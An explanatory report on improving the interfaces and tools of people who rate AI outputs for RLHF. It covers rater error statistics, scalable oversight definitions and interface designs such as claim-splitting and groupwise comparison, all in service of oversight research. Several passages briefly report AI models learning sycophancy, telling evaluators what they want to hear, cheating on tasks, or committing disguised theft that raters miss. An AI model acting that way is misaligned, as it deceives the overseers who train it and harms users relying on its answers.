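# Better interfaces and tools for humans who supervise AI training

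## How human judgments train AI systems, and the proposal to improve them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training AI systems on people's opinions of their output. Developers use it, and methods descended from it, to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The system learns whatever people reward, including mistakes. One proposed remedy is to improve the screen on which people read the outputs and the tools they use to examine them, without changing the people or the training method.

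### From a comparison to a behaviour

A 68-year-old woman who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots might ask a chatbot which painkiller to buy for her sore knee. The model writes two answers of about 800 words each. Answer A is warm and well organised, but its sixth paragraph recommends ibuprofen with food. Answer B is drier, but it is the better answer because it recommends paracetamol and warns against ibuprofen, which makes dangerous bleeding more likely in people on warfarin.

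A rater, a person who judges AI outputs, reads two outputs side by side and picks one. Developers ask for a comparison because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have written. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) addressed a related difficulty. Users have only an implicit grasp of what they want from a system, so the goal is hard to write down as a formula. The paper proposed learning the goal from interaction with the user.

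The rater's choice becomes a training example for a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number r. The standard recipe turns the gap between two scores into a prediction about the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices recorded in a large set of comparisons. Each record usually contains the two texts and the rater's choice, but not the reasons for it. If most raters overlooked the ibuprofen and liked the tone, the reward model learns to give high scores to answers like A.

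From here on the reward model stands in for the raters. The language model writes fresh answers to fresh questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise, averaged over questions x and answers y, is

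r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it was at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No person reads most of these answers. That is what makes the method affordable, and it is also why a mistake that many raters share travels so far: it shapes replies to questions that no rater ever saw.

One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Another, constitutional AI, uses a model that follows written principles to do much of the comparing. Both still involve people, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

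The reward signal is the set of scores or preferences that indicate which of a system's outputs were better. The overseer is the source of that signal, meaning a person together with any tools and AI help they use. In the simplest case, the overseer is one rater who reads two outputs side by side and clicks a button to choose the better one.

### Where the judgment goes wrong

A rater can pick answer A for different reasons. She may have had only four minutes and never reached the sixth paragraph. She may have read every word without knowing that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination. Or the patient may have mentioned warfarin three messages earlier while the rating page shows only the patient's last question, in which case a haematologist would do no better.

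Shi and colleagues emphasize time pressure. Each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, and people short of time make errors that training then builds into the system. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a brief for grant applicants, Ajeya Cotra gave examples where raters lack knowledge or evidence. They may have to judge a translation into a language they cannot read, or an agent acting in a virtual environment that is partly hidden from them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that judges have limited attention, flaws in their reasoning and moral blind spots. It gives computer code as an example of a hard case, since judges often cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

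These errors are common on ordinary material. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 475 people online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The participants could search the web. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the people who rated the same sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. The scoring was a little harsh, because it counted "can't confidently assess" as an error. But participants checked one sentence at a time, a much smaller task than comparing two full medical answers.

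Shi and colleagues found lower accuracy on a wider set of tasks. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of 3,957 items. This figure applies to hard cases, because the team kept only datasets on which its screening AI model scored below 70%.

When human judgments are wrong in a consistent direction, training rewards output that looks good, whether or not it is. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* acknowledged that RLHF depends on people being able to evaluate the task accurately. A model trained on flawed evaluations might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. Cotra describes a capable model that avoids blatant theft, which raters would punish, but enters into obscure financial contracts that amount to theft. Raters could prevent this by penalising every contract they didn't understand, but the resulting model would be much less useful and might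 lose out to models trained simply to maximise profit.

### Scalable oversight

The general problem is how to supervise a system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they use the same term for supervision that solves it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind, illustrated the problem with two lines, one for models' ability to generate work and one for people's ability to supervise it. Standard alignment methods assume that people can more or less evaluate what a model does, and the worry is that this assumption may no longer hold once the lines cross.

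Definitions of scalable oversight differ in a way that matters for interfaces. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of what the task requires. UK AISI's definition depends on whether people can judge the behaviour *efficiently*. The warfarin question is not a scalable oversight problem under Anthropic's definition, since any pharmacist would catch the error. It arguably is one under UK AISI's, because the rater has four minutes and is not a pharmacist. An interface has an obvious use when the knowledge exists but has not reached the rater. Whether it can help when nobody has the knowledge is a much harder question.

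Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest supervising a very large number of outputs, which is a different problem. Elsewhere the older term has broadened, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it for all work on aligning models that are smarter than people. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability widens. For sufficiently powerful systems, their plan for Google DeepMind uses AI to help supervise rather than relying purely on human overseers.

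### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal changes only what the rater sees and can do. The rater is the same person, with the same training and the same four minutes, and the reward model and reinforcement learning algorithm also stay the same.

For the warfarin question, a better page would show the whole conversation, including the drug's name. It could line up the two answers by topic and mark where they disagree about what to take, so the rater could skip most of the 1,600 words. It could also link to a drug-interaction database, and it might let the rater tie her choice to a particular sentence or record that she cannot tell. If she now prefers B, the reward model receives a correct comparison instead of a wrong one, and the later steps of training run as before.

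Some of these changes are to the interface, which covers how the page selects, arranges and shows the outputs, and how a rater can explore them and answer. The database is a tool, a program with a fixed function that the rater runs. UK AISI's code example shows how useful a tool can be, because a rater who cannot tell whether a program works by reading it can often find out by running it. An AI assistant is a model that goes further, giving the rater evidence, criticism or advice but leaving the verdict to her. When the helpers are AI systems that improve over time, the proposal comes close to capability amplification, which combines many uses of a weaker decision-maker with time, people and tools to build a more capable one.

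Many other remedies for poor judgments change something that the proposal holds fixed. UK AISI's agenda includes questions about pooling several raters, weighting their answers by confidence, letting them discuss a case first, and giving them longer to reflect. Cotra suggested automatic checks that throw out judgments likely to be wrong. Any of these may work, and a developer could combine them with a better interface, but they make experiments harder to interpret. If raters with a new interface also spend twice as long on each item, the extra time may explain their better scores.

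The proposal also needs evidence that people judge more accurately with the better interface, and that a system trained on those judgments behaves better. Researchers can test the first claim by giving comparable groups different interfaces and the same items with known answers. Accuracy figures like those of Jain and colleagues can help test the first claim, but they don't show whether the trained system behaves better.

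### Where the idea came from

Researchers worried about the supply of good judgments before there was much interest in interfaces. In 2019 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published an "AI Alignment Research Overview" with a section on "Scalable Reward Generation". According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, he pointed out there that labelling and human oversight would become increasingly difficult.

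Richard Ngo's *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list from the same year, includes the two halves of the remedy as consecutive questions. Ngo asked how to build interfaces that make the most important facts about deployed AI visible to decision-makers, and then how to gather huge numbers of human judgments about AI behaviour while keeping their quality high. The proposal applies the idea behind the first question to the people who supply the training data.

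In 2019, the Alignment Newsletter reported on early experiments by Ought, a research organisation. Participants judged between two answers, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert, by breaking the evaluation into smaller questions. Ought had hoped that participants would work out general strategies for finding the truth, but they did not do so on their own, and Ought planned to have its staff develop such strategies. This suggests that a new working arrangement may not help people without instruction in how to use it.

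In October 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offering up to $1 million per project over two years. One danger it named was "inadequate human feedback": advanced systems may need reward signals for behaviour whose consequences are too difficult or time-consuming for people to evaluate. One of its four research directions was techniques for enhancing human feedback. In the brief for this direction, Cotra suggested that helper models could point out contradictions in an answer or fetch relevant information from the internet, and that raters could split a large evaluation into small pieces. Cotra was particularly interested in having non-experts evaluate work that calls for expertise, such as legal or medical advice, and in how results change with the amount of human labour.

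In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $14.5 million in grants across the whole call. The recipients for work on human feedback included Samuel Bowman of New York University, who later led Anthropic's 2022 paper on measuring scalable oversight.

Cotra's brief leaned towards AI helpers but said little about how to present their help. Bridgers took up that question in the 2024 talk, telling an audience of AI safety researchers that "this really is a human-AI interaction problem". Her team had built an AI fact-checker to assist raters and had to decide whether to show its verdict, and whether to show every search result, only the evidence it cited, or arguments for opposing verdicts. Some of these displays might give raters more information but also make them more likely to accept the assistant's mistakes. Bridgers had no results yet. A year later Jain and colleagues, with Bridgers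 as joint first author, had compared ten forms of assistance, and they called amplified oversight "fundamentally an HCI problem" (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers).

### Who works on it now

The fullest statement of the proposal from the HCI side is *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), by Danqing Shi of the University of Cambridge. Shi criticizes alignment research for concentrating on training algorithms and treating the user interface as an implementation detail. The paper offers a framework for identifying where in the feedback process an interface could help, and includes a preliminary look at six such interfaces.

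Part of the Google DeepMind group has since left to found a nonprofit, Sampura Research. Its announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, reports an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better judges, whether human, AI or a mixture, and then do the research needed to use them in training at the leading laboratories. The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, with 35,613 judgments from 416 raters, is a collaboration between Sampura, the University of California, Berkeley, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions.

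Sampura's founders observe that most work on scalable oversight uses language models in place of human judges. This is partly because experiments then run faster and cost less, and partly because many researchers expect people to matter less as AI improves.

Steinhardt has also moved towards specialised AI. In *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding*, he argues that supervision driven mainly by people will not keep up, and that giving them an ordinary chatbot will not fix this, because a general-purpose model becomes superhuman at oversight only when AI in general is superhuman, which is too late. He wants models trained specifically to help people understand other models. Transluce, an organisation he co-founded, makes one such assistant, Docent, which reads large collections of records of AI agents at work. A user starts with a vague concern, such as whether an agent is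 cheating on its tasks, and Docent offers examples and follow-up questions until the concern becomes a question precise enough to answer. Steinhardt would grade such assistants by whether people who have used them can correctly answer probing questions about the system they are overseeing.

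## What makes a reward signal better

A better interface could improve a reward signal in three ways. It could increase accuracy, so that raters pick the better answer more often. It could make their remaining errors less systematic, so that the errors partly cancel. It could also widen coverage, so that raters judge kinds of behaviour that nobody had judged before. High accuracy doesn't guarantee the other two. A thousand raters could be right about nine answers in ten and all miss the same mistake about ibuprofen, or they could judge every cooking question perfectly and never see a question about drugs.

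### The noisy rater

Researchers usually describe an imperfect rater with the formula that reward models already use, plus one extra number. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, used this version to simulate raters of different abilities before they tested an interface on real ones:

P(A preferred) = exp(βs(A)) / (exp(βs(A)) + exp(βs(B)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the true qualities of the two answers, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely the rater's choices follow quality. Suppose A is better by one point. A rater with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. Close pairs are hard even for the rater with β = 3, who picks A only 57% of the time when it is better by a tenth of a point.

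In these terms, a better interface raises β, but developers rarely know its original value. They usually assume β = 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They can't determine the true value from comparisons alone, because doubling β and halving every difference in quality would produce the same choices. The survey also describes a variant in which raters follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random, which allows for lapses of attention on easy pairs. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a system that overestimates an error-prone rater's β infers the rater's goals poorly, because it treats each slip as strong evidence of what the rater wants.

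A more serious limitation is that the formula can't represent a question most raters get wrong. For any β above zero, it predicts that the better answer wins more than half the time, so enough labels would always identify it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

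### What a more accurate label is worth

As long as errors are random, there is a simple way to put a price on accuracy. If a yes-or-no label is right with probability p, the information it carries, in bits, is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A label carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is chosen by a coin toss.

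In the *DxHF* experiment, raters were right 61.6% of the time with an ordinary page and 66.3% of the time with the new interface. That raises the information per label from about 0.039 to 0.078 bits, so each new label is worth about two of the old ones. A gain of less than five percentage points can double the information because, when accuracy is near 50%, information grows roughly with the square of the distance from 50%. That distance rose from 11.6 to 16.3 points.

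A developer could get a similar improvement by using more raters. Three independent raters who are each right 61.6% of the time reach 67.1% by majority vote, slightly better than one rater with the new interface. Which option is cheaper depends on how much longer each judgment takes with the interface.

The calculation assumes that either answer is equally likely to be better, that raters err equally often in both directions, and that their errors are independent of each other. In this experiment, an answer counted as "right" if it matched a preference that other people had recorded earlier, so a mistake common to both groups counted as correct. The doubling measures how much random error the interface removed, but it doesn't show whether the interface also removed shared errors.

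Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error in their training labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping some of the preferences. Halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers required swapping about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

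### Errors that more raters cannot remove

If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right when all three raters are right (34.3% of the time) or exactly two are (44.1%). But if all three are wrong about the same 30% of items, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that raters who work independently can still share a bias, and that averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. The paper suggests prolonged stress at work as a possible cause but offers no new data for this hypothesis. The statistical point holds whatever the cause. Suppose one comparison in four is a trap like the warfarin question, where the worse answer looks better. If raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 40%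 of the time on traps, their average accuracy is again 70%.

| Why each rater is right 70% of the time | 1 rater | 3 raters | 11 raters | Very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every item | 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% | 100% |
| Independent errors, but one item in four is a trap | 70% | 76.0% | 80.3% | 75% |
| Everyone makes the same errors | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

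When some items are traps that most raters get wrong, extra raters help at first because they correct slips on the ordinary items. Adding more then lowers accuracy, since a large crowd gets almost every trap wrong. Real raters seem to fall somewhere in the middle. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, while three fully independent raters who were each 75.1% accurate would have reached 84.5%. This suggests that some of the raters' errors overlapped.

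*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a related result about training data. In its model, every rater has a personal bias towards some attribute, such as length, and adds it to the quality of any answer that has the attribute. If the true quality of all long answers rises by some amount and every rater's bias falls by the same amount, the probability of each choice stays the same. Comparisons of this kind, however many are collected, can therefore show that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but not how much of the raters' shared preference is bias and how much is a fair response to better answers.

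An interface therefore helps most when it removes errors that raters share. In the example with traps, suppose a link to a drug-interaction database raises accuracy on the traps from 40% to 60%. Average accuracy rises by only five points, about as much as in the DxHF experiment. But most raters now get the traps right, so a very large crowd's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. If the same five points came from fewer slips on ordinary items, the large crowd would stay at 75%.

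Statistical correction is the main alternative. Ferrara and colleagues biased simulated raters towards answers signed with certain names, and their method removed 81 to 95% of the resulting shift in the trained model. With real raters, it removed about half of the length that ordinary training had added to answers. But the developer has to name the bias in advance and decide how much of the raters' shared taste to keep. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating that amount from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. A slow, thorough interface might be worth using for that set even if it were too expensive to use for every label.

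Horter and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate whether each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β for the choices that seem to. The method worked on simulated labels, three-quarters of which favored the biased answer. Neither correction would reliably catch the ibuprofen, because the raters who miss it don't know a relevant fact.

### Which errors raters share

Researchers had evidence of shared errors in 2023, when the models were much weaker. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. In a separate analysis of overall scores, a factual error lowered an answer's score much less than a refusal to reply did. *Style Over Substance* (2023)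 found that crowd raters placed short answers with several major factual errors almost level with correct short answers, at 955 against 963 on an Elo scale, the kind used in chess. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though they missed some. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reported that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

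Raters still prefer longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues analysed 10,461 comparisons by 227 real raters and found that when one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, won about as often against plain ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found a preference for longer answers in about 12,000 votes by people using chatbots with web search. The effect was less than half as large when people wanted to look up a single fact.

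A longer answer is sometimes better, so not all of the link between length and reward is error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods for weakening this link made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where length matters. The size of the bias also varies. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, it was "consistent but modest".

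Evidence conflicts on whether people prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations were associated with higher preference almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero means no association). If the citations caused the preference, people reward the appearance of evidence without opening the links. But the analysis was correlational and relied on a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges of answers to research questions preferred fewer citations in total and penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

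Expertise may explain part of the difference. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found the same preference for fewer citations in the votes that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected for *SciArena*, a site where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. But the questions and the page also differed from those in Search Arena, and either could have affected the votes. SciArena also shows every answer in plain text, a very simple interface change that keeps a shared bias about formatting out of the votes.

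People still trust fuller and more confident answers more than they should. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people adopted a model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on confidently worded answers in other languages as well as in English. Both findings matter for interface design because adding text is an obvious way to try to help raters.

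Some of the clearest recent evidence concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people read or held conversations about personal conflicts. They rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although these answers left them surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 54.6% of 500 people who tried three chatbots chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

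In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement stayed right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. In separate conversations with real people, the accurate version got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction. Extra flattery did not significantly raise ratings above those for the model's ordinary manner, which was already fairly sycophantic.

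Most of these participants rated an AI that talked to them about their own opinions, conflicts or writing. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the agreement, but *Reward Bias Substitution* concludes from earlier work that paid annotators also systematically reward sycophantic answers.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose such errors. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then justify each choice on a new page. On some trials the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. Many praised the answer they had rejected. The new page did not show the two answers side by side, which made the swap hard to spot. The result suggests that a reason given afterwards is weak evidence of why someone chose as they did, though it does not mean that the original choices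 were wrong.

All of this assumes that raters are judging questions with right answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that when one response is clearly better, disagreement is mostly random error that aggregation can fix. They doubt that this holds for questions about values. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and some may have no opinion until they are asked for one. When the team removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, so the inconsistency was affecting the results. A clearer question could fix a misunderstanding about "helpful", but no interface can elicit an opinion that the rater doesn't have.

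### Which behaviours get judged

Accurate judgments do little for behaviour that raters rarely or never see. Hosking and colleagues tested which kinds of error lowered an answer's overall score, and found no measurable effect for harmful content, probably because it appeared in fewer than 1% of the answers. A reward model trained on those scores would have had almost no examples from which to learn that harm is bad, however carefully the raters worked. Developers can show raters rare and serious cases more often than they occur in ordinary use.

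The choice of pairs matters on common questions as well. When two answers differ greatly in quality, the reward model can usually predict the rater's choice and learns little from it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore recommends asking about near-ties, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that, on a limited labelling budget, choosing informative pairs produced stronger reward models than fixed rules did. But the noisy-rater formula predicts the most mistakes on near-ties. Wu measured the effect of such mistakes by reversing 30% of the labels in a training set. Reversing the clearest comparisons left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. If help for raters is expensive, a developer should use it on the close pairs first.

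Coverage also goes out of date. Different models write differently, so comparisons between answers from a closely related model are a more robust guide for training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A developer who reuses old comparisons may have accurate judgments of answers that the new model no longer writes.

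## What an interface can change without giving a verdict

If most raters miss the ibuprofen in answer A, a developer could print "Answer B is better" at the top of the page. Accuracy on that question would go up, but the raters would no longer be judging the answers themselves. Other kinds of help leave more of the judging to them.

| Kind of help | What it adds to the two answers | On the warfarin question | What remains for the rater |
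|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Nothing; it selects, arranges or emphasises what is already there | The page sets the two recommendations side by side | Finding out which is right, and choosing |
| Tool | The result of a program with a fixed function | A database reports that warfarin and ibuprofen interact | Deciding what to look up, and choosing |
| AI assistant | Evidence, criticism or advice from a model | A model warns that answer A could cause bleeding | Deciding whether to believe the warning, and choosing |
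| AI rater | A verdict | A model picks answer B | Nothing |

Presenting answers more clearly doesn't give a rater facts she lacks. If she has never heard of the interaction, she will see sooner that the answers disagree, but she still has to guess which is right. She can look up the interaction in the database if she thinks to. An assistant can point out a danger she would never have looked up, but then she has to decide whether to trust the assistant.

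Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, call such help evaluation support. They divide it into verification support, which helps someone check that an output is correct or suitable, and comprehension support, which helps them understand it. They write about people using AI for their own purposes, but raters do much the same job. When a model writes the code for a to-do list app, for example, the system could add comments to the code, summarise it in plain language, draw a diagram of its structure, or run it. Running the code takes only a tool, but if an AI assistant writes the comments and summary, they may describe what the code was meant to do rather than what it does.

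People can sometimes verify something without understanding it. Terry and colleagues mention the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking it but could not certify all the calculations. Proof-checking software confirmed the result in 2014. Similarly, the rater with a drug database can reject answer A without knowing how either drug works.

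### Where presentation shades into advice

A summary can determine which answer a rater prefers, even if it expresses no opinion and looks like a mere change in presentation. Suppose a model condenses each 800-word answer to 80 words, and its summary of answer A keeps the friendly advice about rest but omits the ibuprofen. A rater who reads only the summaries can't find the flaw, however careful she is. Because the model selected what the rater sees, the summary counts as AI assistance, and if raters rarely open the full text, the model comes close to being an AI rater.

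Highlighting leaves the text unchanged but directs the rater's attention. Marking every drug name on a published list is a form of presentation, since the developer can predict what the program will mark. When a model marks passages it scores as suspicious, the highlighting is a form of criticism, and raters may take the unmarked passages to be safe. If the model wrongly leaves a mention of ibuprofen unmarked, everyone who uses the page is exposed to the same error.

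*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a harder case. Its raters compared answers to search queries on a page that also showed reference notes and an analysis, written by the model in training, of what the searcher wanted. The aim was to base judgments on accurate information rather than intuition, and a rater may well need help with a cryptic query. But when the model misreads a query, its answers and its analysis are likely to share the misreading, so the analysis gives the rater a reason to accept a mistaken answer. The reference notes are safer in this respect because they come from a search, not from the model.

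### Five stages from output to training data

In the framework that Shi proposed in 2026, an output passes through five stages on its way to the rater and back:

1. Data sampling chooses which outputs the rater will see.
2. Visual transformation puts them in a form that is easier to judge, such as a chart.
3. The interactive display lets the rater move between that form and the original.
4. Analysis and interaction is whatever the rater does before answering.
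5. Feedback turns the answer into training data.

Shi compares six interfaces stage by stage. Three have no interactive display. Two of those three are the chat page that Anthropic's crowdworkers used in 2022 and the ranking page for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

InstructGPT's labeling page changed the first and last stages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked people to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

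These comparisons overlap. Leaving ties aside, nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and about 18.5 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one order. The 36 comparisons therefore hold at most about half as much information as 36 independent ones. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the same answer could appear in eight of them, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning those particular answers too closely and predicting new choices less well. Training on all the comparisons from a prompt together solved the problem. It also took less computation, because the model had to process each answer only once. So the new page required a change to the training method, which stays fixed in the simplest version of the proposal.

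Showing people a longer list need not take more time per item. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of responding, including a slider for one item, a choice between two, and several kinds of ranked list. The 360 participants used them to steer a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. With the summaries, ranking a list took longer per screen than choosing from a pair, but no longer per item. People who had to rank summaries without ties also ticked "I don't know" more often, so forbidding ties may lead people to say they don't know when they think two items are equal. Ou and colleagues recommend lists on which people can also show how far apart the items are. With the summaries, such lists did better at shortening the text than ranked lists without ties. The paper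 also reports that they led to higher estimates of people's satisfaction by the program than plain ranked lists did, but the difference in its table is not significant. Neither task had right answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

The question raters are asked is also part of the feedback stage. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A combined question leaves each rater to decide how to weigh the two qualities. Higher agreement doesn't mean the answers are correct, though, since raters who agree may all be wrong. The InstructGPT team dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because answering it took too much speculation about how someone might use the text.

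A page can also ask raters for more than a choice between answers. The raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) first highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers, gave a reason for each, and only then compared the answers overall. On the warfarin question, these highlights and reasons would give the developer some idea whether the raters who chose answer A had noticed the ibuprofen.

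### Comparing groups of robot behaviours

In an early experiment, training a simulated robot to walk forward took more than 700 comparisons of short video clips, and the viewer could not choose which clips came next. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a redesigned interface for this kind of task.

A program groups the robot's recent behaviours by similarity and draws them as a circular chart, with single clips near the centre and larger groups further out. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which three reward models disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons the viewer has already made. The viewer selects two groups, watches the clips, removes any that don't belong and chooses the better group. The chart leaves out the reward models' predicted scores because the designers did not want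 them to influence the viewer. The program therefore uses the models to suggest comparisons without showing the viewer which group they score higher.

A choice between groups of m and n clips could give the reward model m × n pairs to learn from. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all of these pairs, the robots often got stuck on mediocre behaviour, so the final system samples only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. Comparing groups should also reduce mistakes. If a viewer's impression of each clip is off by an independent random amount, the average impression over four clips is typically off by half as much.

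Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot with both the new group-based interface and an ordinary pairwise one, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. The instructions specified which behaviour counted as better, so the team could check the answers. Participants gave 86.7% more preferences with groups, and the error rate was 10.8%, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained with groups did better for seven of the ten participants, and their average score was 1,043, against 648 with pairs. These scores are rarer and more useful evidence than accuracy figures because they measure how the trained system behaves. But with only ten participants, the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Participants also found the new interface harder to use, and one of the best performers called it "more cognitively demanding".

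A larger test used simulated viewers on six tasks. Free exploration of the chart led to final scores 69% higher than pairwise comparison did, a significant difference. Part of the gain may come from the number of preferences, since the explorers supplied 690 on average and the pairwise viewers 400. When every method had the same number of preferences, exploration still scored higher, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.078), and groupwise comparison without exploration scored lower than pairwise comparison. The simulation also favored exploration, because the simulated explorer chose groups by their true scores, which a real viewer has to estimate by watching.

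The chart works best with fewer than 200 clips at a time, and each clip takes only a moment to watch. Long written answers need a different transformation.

### Splitting answers into claims

In the *DxHF* interface of Shi and colleagues, the rater still chooses between two answers, but the page presents them as separate claims. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films and is developing a feature becomes four claims. A smaller model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the page shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines with keyword labels connect similar claims in the two answers. When the rater points at a claim, the page highlights the claims linked to it. She can also sort the claims by relevance, or hide them and read the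 answers as usual.

On the warfarin question, DxHF would pull "take ibuprofen with food" out of the sixth paragraph and show it as a separate claim, probably with a line linking it to answer B's warning against ibuprofen. A rater who knew about the interaction would be much less likely to miss the claim, and one who didn't would at least learn that the answers disagree. The page wouldn't show which claim was wrong, because the models score relevance and similarity rather than truth. DxHF therefore mostly changes how the answers are presented, and assists the rater only a little, by choosing what to fade.

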